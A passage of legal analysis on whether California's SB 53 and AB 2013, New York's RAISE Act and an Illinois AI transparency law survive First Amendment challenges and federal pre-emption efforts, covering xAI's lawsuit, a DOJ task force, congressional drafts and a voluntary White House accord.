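On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has mostly reserved for misleading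 advertising. He thought it too early to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, so he concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

Bernal was also not persuaded that the law was too vague. xAI objected that AB 2013 did not define "dataset," but the company had used the word throughout its own complaint. A developer would have an even harder time arguing that "materially false or misleading" is too vague, because securities law has long used similar words.

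xAI did win the right to sue before the state had tried to punish it. It faced a credible threat of enforcement because California would not rule out acting against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A developer could try to challenge SB 53's bans in the same way. It would not have to announce that it planned to lie. When an advocacy group challenged Ohio's campaign law, the Supreme Court held that it was enough for the group to plan statements that officials might call false.

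xAI has appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal on 18 November and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in all three states' frontier laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who supports California in the case, expects the courts to favor the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech protections, also wants lenient review for laws that give people accurate information about products.

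Even a broad Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois. The appeals court that covers New York has been more willing to uphold disclosure laws. In 2001 it applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont rule on labeling products that contain mercury, although the rule did not aim to prevent deception. California's Attorney General would also probably sue for SB 53's penalty in state court, where judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

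### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can infer pre-emption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or when federal rules leave no room for state ones. A federal agency can pre-empt state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

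President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore works indirectly. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to identify such laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws can lose some federal broadband money, which could persuade a legislature to repeal a law but does not invalidate it.

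The Attorney General announced the task force in a Department of Justice memo dated 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. Creating it did not change any company's duties. For that to happen, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department has to refer a state law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to grant an injunction.

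Alston & Bird thought the task force would probably challenge SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* suggests the task force might argue that the laws compel speech and that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. The commerce argument is weak against the false-statement bans, because a developer can obey all three by telling the truth. It is stronger against differing deadlines and document requirements, but the Supreme Court made even those claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's pork rules although most of the affected farms were in other states.

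So far, the Justice Department has concentrated on Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that the order singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against the law, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). That argument does not apply to a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

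#### Bills and a voluntary accord

Congress could end the uncertainty by overriding state laws, and members of both parties have proposed doing so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covers state laws "related to AI development" (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)), which would very likely include SB 53 and its counterparts unless the draft exempted them. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal appears to have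 become law.

If Congress paused the state laws for three years, a developer might escape penalties for lies it told during the pause, even after the laws took effect again. Whether states could still punish lies told before the pause would depend on the wording of the federal statute.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, cannot pre-empt state law because it is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors could help the states by giving them more outside witnesses to what developers' tests and records show.

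None of these federal measures has legal force against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | Directs federal agencies | None directly; states risk losing some federal money |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Created in January 2026 | None unless a court grants an injunction |
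| Justice Department's Colorado case | Concerns a different kind of law | None |
| House and Senate drafts | Not enacted | None unless Congress passes them |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |

### Would general fraud and consumer law survive?

If Congress overrode the state AI laws, states would try to rely on their general laws against deception. Whether they could do so would depend on the exact wording of the federal statute.

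Whether a federal law overrides a state ban on deception depends heavily on the federal law's wording. One federal law barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court still let smokers sue under Maine's consumer law over cigarettes described as "light," because the Maine law imposed a general duty not to deceive. But the Airline Deregulation Act pre-empts state laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) the Court held that this wording blocked claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law.

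The phrase "related to AI development" is more like the wording of the airline law. If Congress used that phrase without an exception for general consumer law, OpenAI could argue that California's claim about the company's testing assurances was pre-empted too. The state would answer that it was regulating what OpenAI told customers, not how OpenAI developed models. An express exception for laws that apply to every business would largely settle the matter in the state's favor.

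A new federal reporting system could block some state cases even with such an exception. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that people could not use state law to sue over alleged lies to the federal Food and Drug Administration, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. If developers had to send their safety reports to a federal agency, a state might be unable to punish false reports, though it could still pursue a lie told to customers.

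Where general law survived, it would cover most of the public claims that customers rely on. California could keep using the Unfair Competition Law, but if federal law had displaced SB 53, the state could no longer treat a breach of that act as an unlawful practice. States could no longer enforce the duty to follow a published framework, and they would find it harder to punish a false statement in a confidential state filing that no customer saw. Federal securities law would still apply, as would the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive business practices, which only federal officials can enforce.

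A First Amendment defeat would leave the states with fewer alternatives. If a court held that an executive's interview was not commercial speech, the interview would have the same First Amendment protection under consumer law as under SB 53. In the climate case, the Chamber of Commerce itself argued that California could prevent misleading environmental claims through existing anti-fraud laws (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025)). Under *Madigan*, states can still punish fraud in noncommercial speech, but they would have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false and meant to mislead.
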